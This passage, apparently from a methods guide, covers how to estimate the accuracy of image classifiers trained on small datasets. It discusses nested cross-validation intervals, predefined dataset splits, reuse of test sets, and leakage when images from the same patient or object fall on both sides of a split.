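Suppose cross-validation on four folds gives 90.5% and the model trained on those folds scores 88% on the other 200 images. The squared difference is 6.25 in squared percentage points. Subtracting the binomial variance of the 88%, which is 5.28, leaves 0.97, and the square root of that is about 1 point. A single comparison is too noisy to use, and the subtraction can give a negative number. The researcher therefore repeats the comparison with each fold held out in turn, reshuffles the images many times, and averages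 the results before taking the square root.

The average is an estimate for four-fold cross-validation on 800 images, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by 4/5 to estimate the error for all 1,000. They also keep the resulting standard error no lower than the value for 1,000 independent results and no higher than the value for 200. Finally, they correct the estimate itself for the smaller training sets.

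The simulations used logistic regression to compare three kinds of 90% interval. The first is calculated as if all cross-validation results were independent, the second uses the nested scheme with ten folds and 200 reshuffles, and the third comes from a single 80/20 split. The table shows how often each interval missed the true error of a model trained on all the data. A 90% interval should miss it 10% of the time. The last two rows differ in how predictable the classes are and in whether neighbouring measurements are correlated.

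| Cases and measurements | Ordinary interval missed | Nested interval missed | Single-split interval missed | Nested width relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 measurements, harder task | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| 100 cases, 20 measurements, easier task | 14% | 5% | 20% | 1.47 |
| 200 cases, 1,000 measurements | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.66 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 measurements | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 |
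| 90 cases, 1,000 correlated measurements | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.80 |

The nested intervals had miss rates closer to 10% than the ordinary intervals did in every row except the second. In that row, they missed too rarely by about as much as the ordinary ones missed too often. The single-split intervals were more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones but still missed too often, because they were centred on the accuracy of a model trained on 80% of the data. In the second row, models trained on 80 cases had an average error of 33.3%, compared with 28.7% for models trained on all 100.

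The ordinary interval is less of a problem when there are many more cases than measurements per case. In linear regression with 20 measurements per case, its coverage was poor up to about 400 cases and acceptable after that. That threshold does not carry over to image classification, because a fine-tuned network has far more parameters than the regression but starts from pretrained weights.

The main drawback of the nested scheme is computing time. With K folds, each reshuffle requires training up to K² models, or 25 for five folds. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for penalized regression models, but researchers who fine-tune networks still have to train every model.

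### Which accuracy the interval should contain

The nested interval is meant for the true accuracy of the one model trained on the full dataset. Bates and colleagues chose this target even though they found that cross-validation estimates the learning procedure's average accuracy more precisely. They did so because their comparison with held-out data measures the error in estimating that model's accuracy, and they knew of no similar way to measure the error in estimating the average.

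For linear regression with normally distributed data, cross-validation has been proved to estimate the average error over models more precisely than the error of one model. The proof applies in the limit where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases. In that setting, the cross-validation estimate and the model's own error become uncorrelated, so the average squared difference between them is approximately the squared bias plus the variance of the estimate plus the variance in true error between models. The last term drops out when the target is the average error over models. An interval for one model's error therefore has to be wider than an interval for the procedure's average error.

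In practice, it may make little difference whether the target is the model's own error or the average error. In Bates and colleagues' logistic regression simulations, switching from the first to the second changed the share of intervals that missed by at most three percentage points, for both the ordinary and the nested intervals. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, also found similar coverage for the two targets with every method they tested, but they warn that the two can differ substantially for flexible models with many inputs.

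### Which intervals held up on small datasets

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction tasks using tabular data. For most combinations of task, model and dataset size, they drew 500 separate datasets of 100 to 10,000 cases each and measured true performance on another 100,000 cases. To have enough data, they simulated it for all but one of the tasks, in some cases with a language model trained to imitate real tables.

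They first discarded methods whose coverage was on average more than ten percentage points too low or whose intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. After examining the rest more closely, they kept five. The table gives the number of models each needs in a setup that worked well, or in its usual form.

| Method | Models trained | Result for 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Nested scheme, five folds, 25 reshuffles | 625 | Accurate coverage at 100 and 500 cases, slightly wide |
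| Conservative-Z, 25 pairs of halves | 510 | Accurate coverage at 100 and 500 cases, slightly wide |
| Nadeau-Bengio correction, 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 | Very good average coverage |
| Single 90/10 split | 1 | About 91% coverage on average, much wider |
| Ordinary cross-validation interval | 5 or 10 | Narrow, coverage somewhat too low, poor for decision trees |

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed conservative-Z. The researcher repeatedly divides the dataset into two halves, averages the accuracy over several random train/test splits within each half, and compares the two averages. The halves don't overlap, so the difference between the averages reflects the whole variance, including the part that the fold spread misses. Each average uses only half the data, which makes the intervals somewhat too wide.

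Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the nested scheme or Conservative-Z for datasets of up to 100 cases. For larger ones, they recommend the Nadeau-Bengio correction with at least 25 random splits, or a reduced form of Conservative-Z that needs 105 models. The nested scheme did noticeably worse with a small neural network when they cut it to three reshuffles, or 75 models. The limits meant to catch implausible values then set almost all its standard errors.

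The 90/10 ratio matters because training on fewer cases lowers the accuracy at the centre of the interval, so an interval of the right width can still be centred too low. This matters more as the interval narrows. When models were still improving with more data, the coverage of the ordinary cross-validation interval fell as datasets grew. That interval has a mathematical guarantee for large samples, but only for the average accuracy of the k models trained during cross-validation, not for the final model.

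In the running example, 25 random 90/10 splits would each have 100 test images, and the typical spread in accuracy across splits would be about 3 points. The corrected 95% interval would be ± 2.4 points. An unlimited number of splits would only reduce it to ± 2.0 points.

A second benchmark used real datasets, but its reference values for the true AUC were less reliable. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) split each of up to 1,850 tabular datasets in half, using one half to estimate the true AUC and the other to calculate a 95% interval for AUC from 5-fold cross-validation.

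The usual interval, with a multiplier of 1.96, contained the held-out AUC only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the t value raised this to 70%. In a further comparison with logistic regression and decision trees, the Nadeau-Bengio correction reached about 76%. The best method multiplied the fold spread by 1.96 without dividing by √5 and reached 87%. Roth also calls this method Conservative-Z, but it does not halve the data.

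These percentages make the intervals look worse than they are. The held-out half is about as large as the half used for cross-validation, so the reference is about as noisy as the estimate. A perfect 95% interval based on the normal distribution would contain such a noisy reference only about 83% of the time, so the 87% may be good coverage, and the intervals could be slightly too wide. Noise in the reference can't explain the 55%, however, because that figure would have been about 76% if the folds were independent.

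The result for the Nadeau-Bengio correction is also puzzling. With five folds and the t value, the corrected interval should extend 1.86 fold spreads to either side of the average, close to the 1.96 of the best method (±2.8 and ±3.0 points in the running example). Yet Roth reports 76% coverage both for the basic correction and for a version with a t value, and says the different multipliers cancel out. If both calculations used 1.96 as the multiplier instead of the t value, the intervals would extend only 1.31 fold spreads, which would fit the lower coverage.

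Roth also repeated cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn from the original with replacement. For decision trees, the resulting intervals contained the held-out AUC only 22% of the time. Roth blames the instability of the trees. Another likely cause is that a bootstrap sample contains copies of the same case. These copies can end up in both the training and test folds, and a decision tree easily memorises them.

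Neither benchmark included fine-tuned image networks. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that even the best methods tended to do worse when training involved more randomness, and they tested their neural network only on tables with 5,000 cases. The gains that Eve and colleagues measured on PatchCamelyon suggest that the Nadeau-Bengio correction may be too cautious about test-set noise for fine-tuned image networks. But those gains leave out training variation, which an interval for the learning procedure must also allow for.

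## Using the split that comes with a dataset

Many image datasets come with a predefined split. The publisher may provide one list of training files and one of test files, several pairs of such lists, or a set of folds. Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same split, but they also share any error that comes from that choice of test images.

### What a shared split makes possible

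With a predefined split, a researcher can compare a new method with published results without retraining the older methods, because all the methods use the same test images and the same number of training images. Many published results on Oxford Flowers-102, however, differ in their test images or in their number of training images.

Sharing the test images also reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate, and each misclassifies half of the images the other gets wrong. If two teams test them on separate random sets of 200 images, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.09/200), or 3.0 points. On a shared test set of 200 images, only the 10% that exactly one network misclassifies affect the difference, so the standard error is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points.

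A predefined split also stops researchers from picking a favourable one. Someone who drew ten random 80/20 splits of the 1,000 images in the running example and reported only the best score would overstate the accuracy by about 3 points on average, and readers couldn't tell. A single split also takes less compute, since it needs one training run instead of the five or more for cross-validation.

### Why a random seed is not enough

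Some papers describe their split only by its proportions and a random seed. The seed determines which positions in the list of images go into the test set, but not which images are in those positions. Two computers may list the same files in different orders, and removing one damaged file moves every later image up a place. If two teams used the same seed on 1,000 images listed in unrelated orders, their test sets of 200 would have about 40 images in common. The same seed can also produce different numbers in another program or after a software update.

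One remedy is to sort the images by content before splitting them, so that the original order of the files makes no difference. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) describes a program that calculates a hash for each image, a short code derived from its pixel values, and sorts the images by that code. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash, though, so a published list of file names is still safer. Readers can also use the list to check whether all the images of one patient are in the same part.

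Results are even harder to compare when researchers create a small dataset by sampling from a large one. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tune It or Don't Use It* that two papers using samples of the same large dataset are not directly comparable, because the samples contain different images.

### How four datasets are divided

Publishers of image datasets have chosen quite different arrangements.

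| Dataset | Labelled images | What the publisher provides | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Flowers | 1,360 | Three splits | Different in each split |
| Describable Textures | 5,640 | Ten splits | 1,880 in each split |
| STL-10 | 13,000 | Ten training subsets of 1,000 and one test set | 8,000, always the same |
| RetinaMNIST | 1,600 | One split | 400 |

17 Flowers has 80 photographs of each of 17 kinds of flower. The notes to the *17 Flower Category Database* describe three splits, each with its own training, validation and test files. Nilsback and Zisserman, who used the dataset in a 2006 paper, averaged their results over all three.

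The Describable Textures Dataset has 120 images for each of 47 textures, such as "blotchy" and "braided". According to the description in Hugging Face's *Describable Textures Dataset*, the dataset's creators divided the images into equal training, validation and test parts ten times and used all ten splits for evaluation. TensorFlow's catalogue calls this a 10-fold cross-validation partition, but the splits are closer to repeated random splits. The test sets can't be ordinary folds, which don't overlap, because each contains a third of the images and the average image is in more than three of them.

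Most users now seem to get only one of the ten splits. TensorFlow provides the first, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.dtd* loads the first unless the user asks for another. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Describable Textures Dataset (DTD)* notes that recent papers use only the first. By Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, averaging over all ten would cut the variance from the test images to 40% of what it is with a single split. At an accuracy of 75%, that would reduce the standard error from 1.0 to 0.6 percentage points.

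STL-10 is meant for methods that learn mainly from unlabelled images, of which it has 100,000. git-disl's *The STL-10 dataset* lists 500 labelled training images and 800 test images for each of ten classes, with the training images divided into ten "pre-defined folds". Each fold has 1,000 images, according to Gemfury's *stl10.py*, a copy of the code that loads the dataset in PyTorch. Ten folds of that size drawn from 5,000 images must overlap, so they aren't cross-validation folds. Stanford University, which hosts the dataset, describes them as the images to use in ten training trials.

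A researcher trains ten networks on 1,000 images each and tests all ten on the same 8,000 images. Averaging the scores reduces the variation from training but not the error from the choice of test images. That error is small here because 8,000 test images give a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points at 80% accuracy. The design works well for studying small training sets, but it needs far more labelled test images than most researchers with a small dataset have.

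RetinaMNIST, one of the small datasets in MedMNIST, contains photographs of the back of the eye, which a network must sort into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Barnard gives its official split as 1,080 training, 120 validation and 400 test images. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error on the 400 test images is 2.5 points, so a published result could easily be 4 or 5 points from the true accuracy. On the 120 validation images it is 4.6 points, which makes them a weak basis for choosing between similar settings.

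An official split may also differ from a random one. Barnard pooled the official parts of two MedMNIST datasets, redivided them at random 20 times in the same proportions, and compared the pixel values of the training and test images using seven statistical measures. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 5,856 chest X-rays, the training and test images differed more in the official split than in the typical random one on all seven measures. On RetinaMNIST, they clearly did so on only three. Cross-validation on the pooled X-rays would therefore measure accuracy on test images that resemble the training images more closely than the official test images do.

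### Five datasets, three training splits

In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark with several predefined splits to compare methods designed for learning from few images, without pretraining. They cut four large datasets down to 50 or 80 training images per class and used a fifth, CUB, unchanged.

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Test images | Training splits | Test sets |
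|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | Everyday objects | 500 | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 5,794 | 1 | 1 |
| ISIC 2018 | Skin lesions | 560 | 1,944 | 3 | 3 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 500 | 19,500 | 3 | 3 |
| CLaMM | Medieval handwriting | 600 | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |

They used the official test set where there was one. ISIC 2018 and EuroSAT had no usable test set, so they drew a new one for each training split. Among the four reduced datasets, the test set is more than three times as large as the training set in ISIC 2018 and CLaMM, and many times larger in the other two. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of training images and from tuning.

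Brigato and colleagues searched for settings separately on each training split. They trained networks with 100 or 250 different settings on about 60% of the split's images and used the other 40% to choose among the settings. They then trained ten networks with the chosen settings on all the images in the split, using different random seeds, and measured their balanced accuracy on the test images. Each published figure is an average over 30 networks, ten from each of three searches. CUB has only one training split, so they repeated the search three times on the same images.

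The 2022 paper gives only these averages, so it doesn't directly show how much the results varied between splits. But the 2021 version of the benchmark used a single split and ten networks per method, and most of its methods appear again in 2022. The next table compares the two versions. The baseline is an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy loss. The last column gives the average absolute change across the baseline and seven other methods.

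| Dataset | Baseline in 2021 | Baseline in 2022 | Average change, eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | 58.2% | 55.2% | 0.9 points |
| CUB | 71.4% | 70.8% | 1.4 points |
| ISIC 2018 | 67.2% | 64.5% | 1.7 points |
| EuroSAT | 90.3% | 90.6% | 0.8 points |
| CLaMM | 75.3% | 70.2% | 3.3 points |

The training and test sets for CUB stayed the same, but repeating the search for settings still changed the results by 1.4 points on average. The changes on ciFAIR-10, EuroSAT and ISIC 2018 are about that size or smaller, so they don't clearly show an effect of the split. The change on CLaMM is more than twice as large as the one on CUB. If the 2021 split is one of the three used in 2022, the baseline averaged 67.6% on the other two, nearly 8 points lower than on the 2021 split.

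Rankings also changed: among the same ten methods, the baseline fell from first in 2021 to fourth in 2022 on both ciFAIR-10 and CLaMM. Harmonic Networks, a design that builds its filters from preset wave patterns, had the highest average over these five datasets in both versions, but its lead over the baseline grew from 0.7 to 3.8 points. A researcher who had only the 2021 results could reasonably have concluded that the two methods performed equally well.

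The table lists eight methods and leaves out two for which Brigato and colleagues probably did not repeat all the experiments. The 2022 figures for one, the cosine loss, match those from 2021 to two decimal places on all five datasets. The figures for the other, a penalty on gradients, match on three datasets. The average of 30 networks on three splits would almost never match the average of ten networks on one split that closely, even on a single dataset.

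Comparing methods on the same split can still be unfair if researchers tune one more carefully than another. An earlier paper compared the cosine loss with the standard loss on CUB's official split and reported 67.6% accuracy for the cosine loss and 51.9% for the standard loss. When Brigato and colleagues tuned both with the same type of network, the cosine loss reached 66.9% and the standard loss 70.8%.

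### An error that every paper shares

Suppose the publisher of the 1,000 images in the running example releases a fixed split whose 200 test images are easier than average, so networks with a true accuracy of 90% tend to score 93%. About one random test set in six gives an error of at least 3 points in one direction or the other. Fifty papers that use this split might report accuracies close to 93% and seem to confirm one another. Averaging their results would still give a figure about 3 points too high, because they all used the same test images.

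Repeated use of one test set can make the results less accurate over time. Many researchers use the same test scores to decide which designs to keep and build on, and some of those designs scored well by luck. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test images.

The effect shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose 50 networks all have a true accuracy of 90%, and any two of them share half their errors. On 200 test images, the part of the noise that differs between networks has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the best of the 50 will score about 3.6 points above their average. On 10,000 test images, it will score only 0.5 points above it. This assumes that researchers pick the best of 50 finished networks, and the effect could be larger if they used each score to design the next network.

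### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been testing networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for almost a decade. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment to find out whether this had inflated the results. The researchers collected about 2,000 new test images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords, such as "stealth bomber" within the airplane class. One researcher selected images according to the original instructions, and a second removed any that were unclear. They tested no networks on the new images until the new set was complete.

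All 30 models were less accurate on the new images, by 4 to 15 points. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used kinds of network, fell from about 93% to 85%. With 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.2 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

Recht and colleagues also checked whether cross-validation would have predicted the drop in accuracy. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts, held out one part at a time for testing, and trained on the other four plus the official test images, so each network still trained on the usual 50,000 images.

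| Network | Official test set | Five cross-validation rounds | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.0% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

The accuracies from the five rounds were within half a point of each other but 4 to 9 points higher than the accuracy on the new images. Cross-validation can only estimate accuracy on images like those in the dataset, and the new images evidently differed in some way, despite the care taken to match them.

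The same table is also evidence against overfitting to the test set. The networks scored slightly higher on the held-out training images than on the official test images, but they should have scored lower if years of competition had made them especially good on the test images. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers had developed these designs while training on the images that were later held out.

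In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with more models and added ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on 10,000 new ImageNet images. On both datasets, though, the models stayed in almost the same order. The accuracy on the new images closely followed a straight line:

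CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

For a CIFAR-10 network with an original accuracy of 93.5%, the line predicts 85.3% on the new images. Each additional point on the official test set corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new images. The newest models lost the least accuracy there, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, since they had the most opportunity to benefit from repeated testing.

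Recht and colleagues think accuracy dropped mainly because the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten online workers per image whether it showed the class in question, then used the answers to build three test sets from the same pool of candidates. In the first, workers had selected the average image 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original images, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In the second, the average selection rate was 85%, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third, it was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels, so a small change in how people select images can alter accuracy by 14 points.

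The studies do not completely rule out overfitting. If it had lowered every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount, the order and the line would have looked the same. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would probably require new images drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones. The new CIFAR-10 test set is also too small to show whether models within one percentage point of each other kept their order.

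### When the test set has only a few hundred images

The 2019 study's finding about rankings does not hold for a test set of 200 images. Its CIFAR-10 models ranged from 83% to 98% on the official test set, where the standard error was about 0.3 points. Most of the differences between models were much larger than that, so their ranking was bound to be fairly stable. On a small dataset, the leading methods often differ by less than the standard error of a single score. Picking the best of 50 equally good networks then inflates the reported accuracy by several points, as calculated above, and the selected network is no better than the others on new images.

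Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why repeated testing may have done little harm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One is that researchers made limited use of the test scores, for instance by building only on models that clearly improved on the best earlier result. On a small test set, fewer real improvements are large enough to stand out. The other is that the networks are similar and share many errors, so one is less likely to score much higher than the rest by chance. Networks may also share many errors on small datasets, but the PatchCamelyon experiments by Eve and colleagues suggest that those fine-tuned on a few hundred images often make different mistakes.

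The drop in accuracy on new images is just as relevant to small datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most models lost more accuracy on the new test images than redrawing a split typically adds or removes.

### Predefined folds

Publishing a set of folds keeps many of the benefits of a shared split and uses every image for testing. With five folds of 200 images, the advantage of the best of 50 equally good networks falls from 3.6 to about 1.6 points, because each network is now tested on 1,000 images. Researchers can compare two methods fold by fold, and nobody can choose a favourable assignment of images to folds.

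How images are assigned to folds affects the result even though cross-validation tests every image, as Singh and colleagues found when they reshuffled the same patients. To see how much it matters, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, simulated 100 laboratories that shared one dataset. They randomly assigned the cases to ten folds separately for each laboratory.

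They also simulated laboratories that each collect their own dataset. With 20 cases and a true accuracy of about 90%, many of those laboratories got results near 85% or above 95%, but the results were centred on the true value. The laboratories that shared a dataset agreed more closely, but their results were biased in the same direction because the shared sample was unrepresentative. The data were artificial, with two measurements per case, and the models were simple linear classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for images.

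Predefined folds would remove the disagreement between laboratories that use the same dataset, but not the bias their results share. Every image would also be used for training in at least one round, leaving no separate test set for a final check. Experience with the Describable Textures Dataset also suggests that many researchers will run only the first split if their software loads it by default.

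### BenchMake and deliberately hard test sets

Most predefined splits are roughly random. Barnard designed BenchMake to choose unusual images for testing, on the grounds that a benchmark should be difficult. The user supplies a dataset and the share to set aside for testing, and the program works in four steps:

1. It turns each image into a row of pixel values, sorts the rows by their hashes and scales the values to between 0 and 1.
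2. It looks for as many extreme profiles, or archetypes, as there should be test images. The method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every image as a mixture of archetypes with no negative amounts.
3. For each archetype in turn, it finds the most similar image that it has not already chosen, measured by the straight-line distance between pixel values.
4. The chosen images become the test set, and the rest become the training set.

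Other researchers can recreate the split from the dataset and the fraction of it used for testing, without a list of files, but only if the program fixes the small random values from which the published algorithm starts the factorisation.

Barnard tried BenchMake on ten datasets of different kinds, including the two from MedMNIST, and trained an untuned random forest on each split. The forest did worse on the BenchMake test set than on the alternatives for eight of the ten. For the two image datasets, the training and test images also differed far more with BenchMake than with the official or random splits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, one measure of this difference, averaged 0.15 for RetinaMNIST with random splits, and was 0.24 with the official split and 3.3 with BenchMake. The usual maximum for this measure is 1, so Barnard's scale is not standard, but it should still rank the three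 kinds of split correctly.

Barnard counts a large difference between training and test images as a sign of a better split, but it makes the split worse for estimating accuracy on new images of the same kind. A network will usually be less accurate on the most unusual fifth of a dataset than on typical images, and removing those images from training lowers its accuracy on them further. For medical images, Varoquaux and Colliot recommend a balanced split instead. A BenchMake split is better suited to a competition, where only the ranking matters, though the method that ranks first on unusual images may not be the best on ordinary ones.

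Unusual pixel values don't necessarily make an image hard to classify. An overexposed photograph may still show an obvious case of disease. BenchMake also ignores the labels, so it does not stratify, and Barnard found that the RetinaMNIST test images were unevenly spread over the five grades. It doesn't keep images from one patient together either. If the publisher adds images later, users have to run the program again, and the new test set may include images from the old training set.

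## Keeping test images out of training and tuning

Test-set noise is as likely to lower reported accuracy as to raise it, but two common mistakes nearly always raise it. One is training on images that are closely related to the test images. The other is using the test images to choose settings, when to stop training, or the best of several runs. Both mistakes affect fixed splits and cross-validation alike, and adding more folds does not correct them.

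### Groups and grouped folds

Suppose the 1,000 images in the running example come from 100 patients, with ten images each. Each patient's images form a group, a set of images that are not independent. Photographs of one object or slices of one scan are groups too. After a random 80/20 split, the average test image has 7.2 of the other nine images from its group in the training set. If all ten have the same label, as is usual when the label is a diagnosis, the network can classify the test image correctly by recognising the patient or the scanner. The reported accuracy then applies to new images of patients already in the training set, but a hospital needs to know the accuracy on new patients. Researchers call this problem data leakage.

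More folds make the overlap worse. On average, 8.1 of a test image's nine companions are in the training set with 10-fold cross-validation, and all nine are with leave-one-out.

The remedy is to assign whole groups to folds. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, did this for 4,160 photographs of 172 discarded objects, such as syringes and potato peels. There are 23 classes with five to ten objects each. They built five folds as follows:

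1. Within each class, sort the objects by their number of photographs.
2. Put the five largest objects into different folds.
3. Put each remaining object into the fold that has the fewest photographs of that class so far.

Every class then appears in every fold, and no object appears in more than one. The folds each contain 740 to 936 photographs of 32 to 38 objects. A class with three objects could appear in at most three folds, so the class with the fewest objects limits the useful number of folds.

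The method works because each object belongs to one class. If patients have images of several classes, a program has to balance the classes as well as it can while keeping patients together. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria in blood cells, uses such a program. Before each round, its code also compares the patient lists and stops if any patient is on both lists.

Researchers also have to decide which images belong in the same group. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) warn in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* that keeping each scan's images together may not be enough if a patient has several scans of the same tissue. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* that having a patient's other eye in the training set raised the AUC by 1.2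 points on a scale of 100.

Many datasets don't record the groups. Jahan and colleagues reconstructed theirs with a program that grouped consecutive photographs that looked alike, then checked the groups by eye on sheets of thumbnails.

### Why the number of groups governs the noise

Grouped folds remove the inflation, but the accuracy they give is noisier than the number of images suggests. Suppose n test images come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) for two images in the same group. Each group contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the standard error becomes:

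standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)r))

With 200 test images from 20 patients and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 points if r is 0, 4.1 points if r is 0.3, and 6.7 points if r is 1, the same as for 20 independent images. If r is 0.3, collecting ten times as many images of the same 20 patients would reduce the standard error only to 3.7 points. Ten times as many patients, with ten images each, would reduce it to 1.3 points.

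The waste photographs show how large the effect can be. The best network, ConvNeXt-T, averaged a macro-F1 of 98.0% over the five folds. Macro-F1 is the average over classes of the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The network's scores had a spread of 2.7 points across folds, whereas about 830 independent photographs per fold would give a spread of only about 0.4 points. A few difficult objects caused much of the spread. All 11 pretrained networks misclassified one potato peel, and three of the five hardest objects were in the fifth fold, where the pretrained networks scored only 89% to 94%.

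A confidence interval therefore has to treat each group of images as one unit. Jahan and colleagues redrew the 172 objects with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all photographs of each object drawn, and got a 95% interval of 94.5% to 99.4% for ConvNeXt-T. The lower end is probably too low. Some redraws miss all five objects of a small class, and if the calculation then gives that class a score of zero, the average over 23 classes drops by 4.3 points. The intervals of all 11 pretrained networks extend 4.3 to 4.6 points below their scores.

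### The same network scored by image and by patient

The inflation varies widely between datasets. One of the best-studied datasets contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of brain tumour. Badža and Barjaktarović (2020), in *Classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, tested a small network of their own design on it with 10-fold cross-validation. Its accuracy was 95.4% when they split the data by image and 84.5% when they split it by patient, so the error rate more than tripled. When they enlarged the dataset with altered copies of the images, the figures were 96.6% and 88.5%. A single test showed a similar gap, 97.4% against 90.4%. The paper uses the by-image figures to compare the network with earlier methods.

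Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested four pretrained networks on the same slices. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when they split the slices by image than when they split them by patient. Both kinds of fold had the same number of slices of each tumour type, so neither fold size nor class balance can explain the difference. When they repeated the comparison for two of the networks with new splits and seeds, the difference stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points.

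They also tested more directly whether the overlap causes the gap. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training set either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices from other patients with the same tumour types. In one fold, the test patients' own slices gave ResNet50 an advantage of 5.9 points and DenseNet121 an advantage of 4.5. In another, the advantages were only 0.2 and 1.9 points. The overlap can evidently help a lot, but how much depends on the patients. The experiment can't show whether the networks recognised a patient's anatomy, the position of the tumour or the scanner.

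The largest gap comes from retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce cross-sections of tissue. Consecutive slices of one scan are nearly identical, even in their noise. Tampu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 3,231 images from 45 people and repeated 5-fold cross-validation ten times. Average accuracy was 89.9% when they split the data by image and 60.3% when they split it by patient. The standard deviation over the 50 networks rose from 2.9 to 7.8 points, which is consistent with test sets of only about ten people. The by-image average looked precise because it covered 50 results, but it was about 30 points too high.

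A predefined split can have the same flaw. In an older version of another, much larger OCT dataset, 92% of the official test images came from patients who also had images in the training set. The same small network scored 91.1% on that split but 66.9% when Tampu and colleagues divided the images by patient. The next version has no patients in both sets, and accuracy on its official split was 70.4%.

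In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) made the comparison using tiles, which are small squares cut from microscope images of tissue. The table lists their results with others from above. The figures are accuracies, except that the ResNet50 row gives balanced accuracy and the results for the waste photographs are macro-F1 scores.

| Images and network | Images | Patients or objects | Split by image | Split by patient or object |
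|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, small custom network | 3,064 | 233 | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| Brain tumours, pretrained ResNet50 | 3,064 | 233 | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Retinal OCT, three classes | 3,231 | 45 | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Breast tissue OCT, two classes | 18,480 | 45 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Breast tumour tiles, two classes | 2,013 | 82 | 99.5% | 87.0% |
| Breast tumour tiles, eight classes | 2,013 | 82 | 95.9% | 67.9% |
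| Tiles from 11 organs | 26,174 | 83 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Waste, MobileNetV3-L from scratch | 4,160 | 172 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| Waste, MobileNetV3-L pretrained | 4,160 | 172 | 100.0% | 97.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how the network started and how it was trained. Without pretraining, the network lost 18.7 points on unfamiliar objects, and with pretraining it lost 2.1. On the by-image split the two were only 1.8 points apart, so a researcher who used that split would have thought pretraining hardly mattered. Pretraining doesn't always prevent a large drop, though. The pretrained networks for the breast tumour tiles lost 12.5 and 28 points.

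Overlap can raise the score of even a method that learns little from the new images. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used a pretrained network without fine-tuning to describe blood cells and trained only a simple classifier on the descriptions. Splitting by image still raised the AUC by about 0.04.

Splitting by image remains common. Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 waste classification studies and found that 20 had split by image without grouping. Another nine did not describe their split.

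### When overlap does no visible harm

Scores on the tiles from 11 organs were not inflated, probably for two reasons. Telling a liver from a lung is easy, so the score is already 99.8% when the tiles are split by patient, which leaves almost no room for an increase. The 83 donors also contributed 265 slides, presumably from different organs in most cases, so recognising the donor doesn't reveal the organ. The hazelnut scores also did not rise when kernels from one scan could be on both sides of the split.

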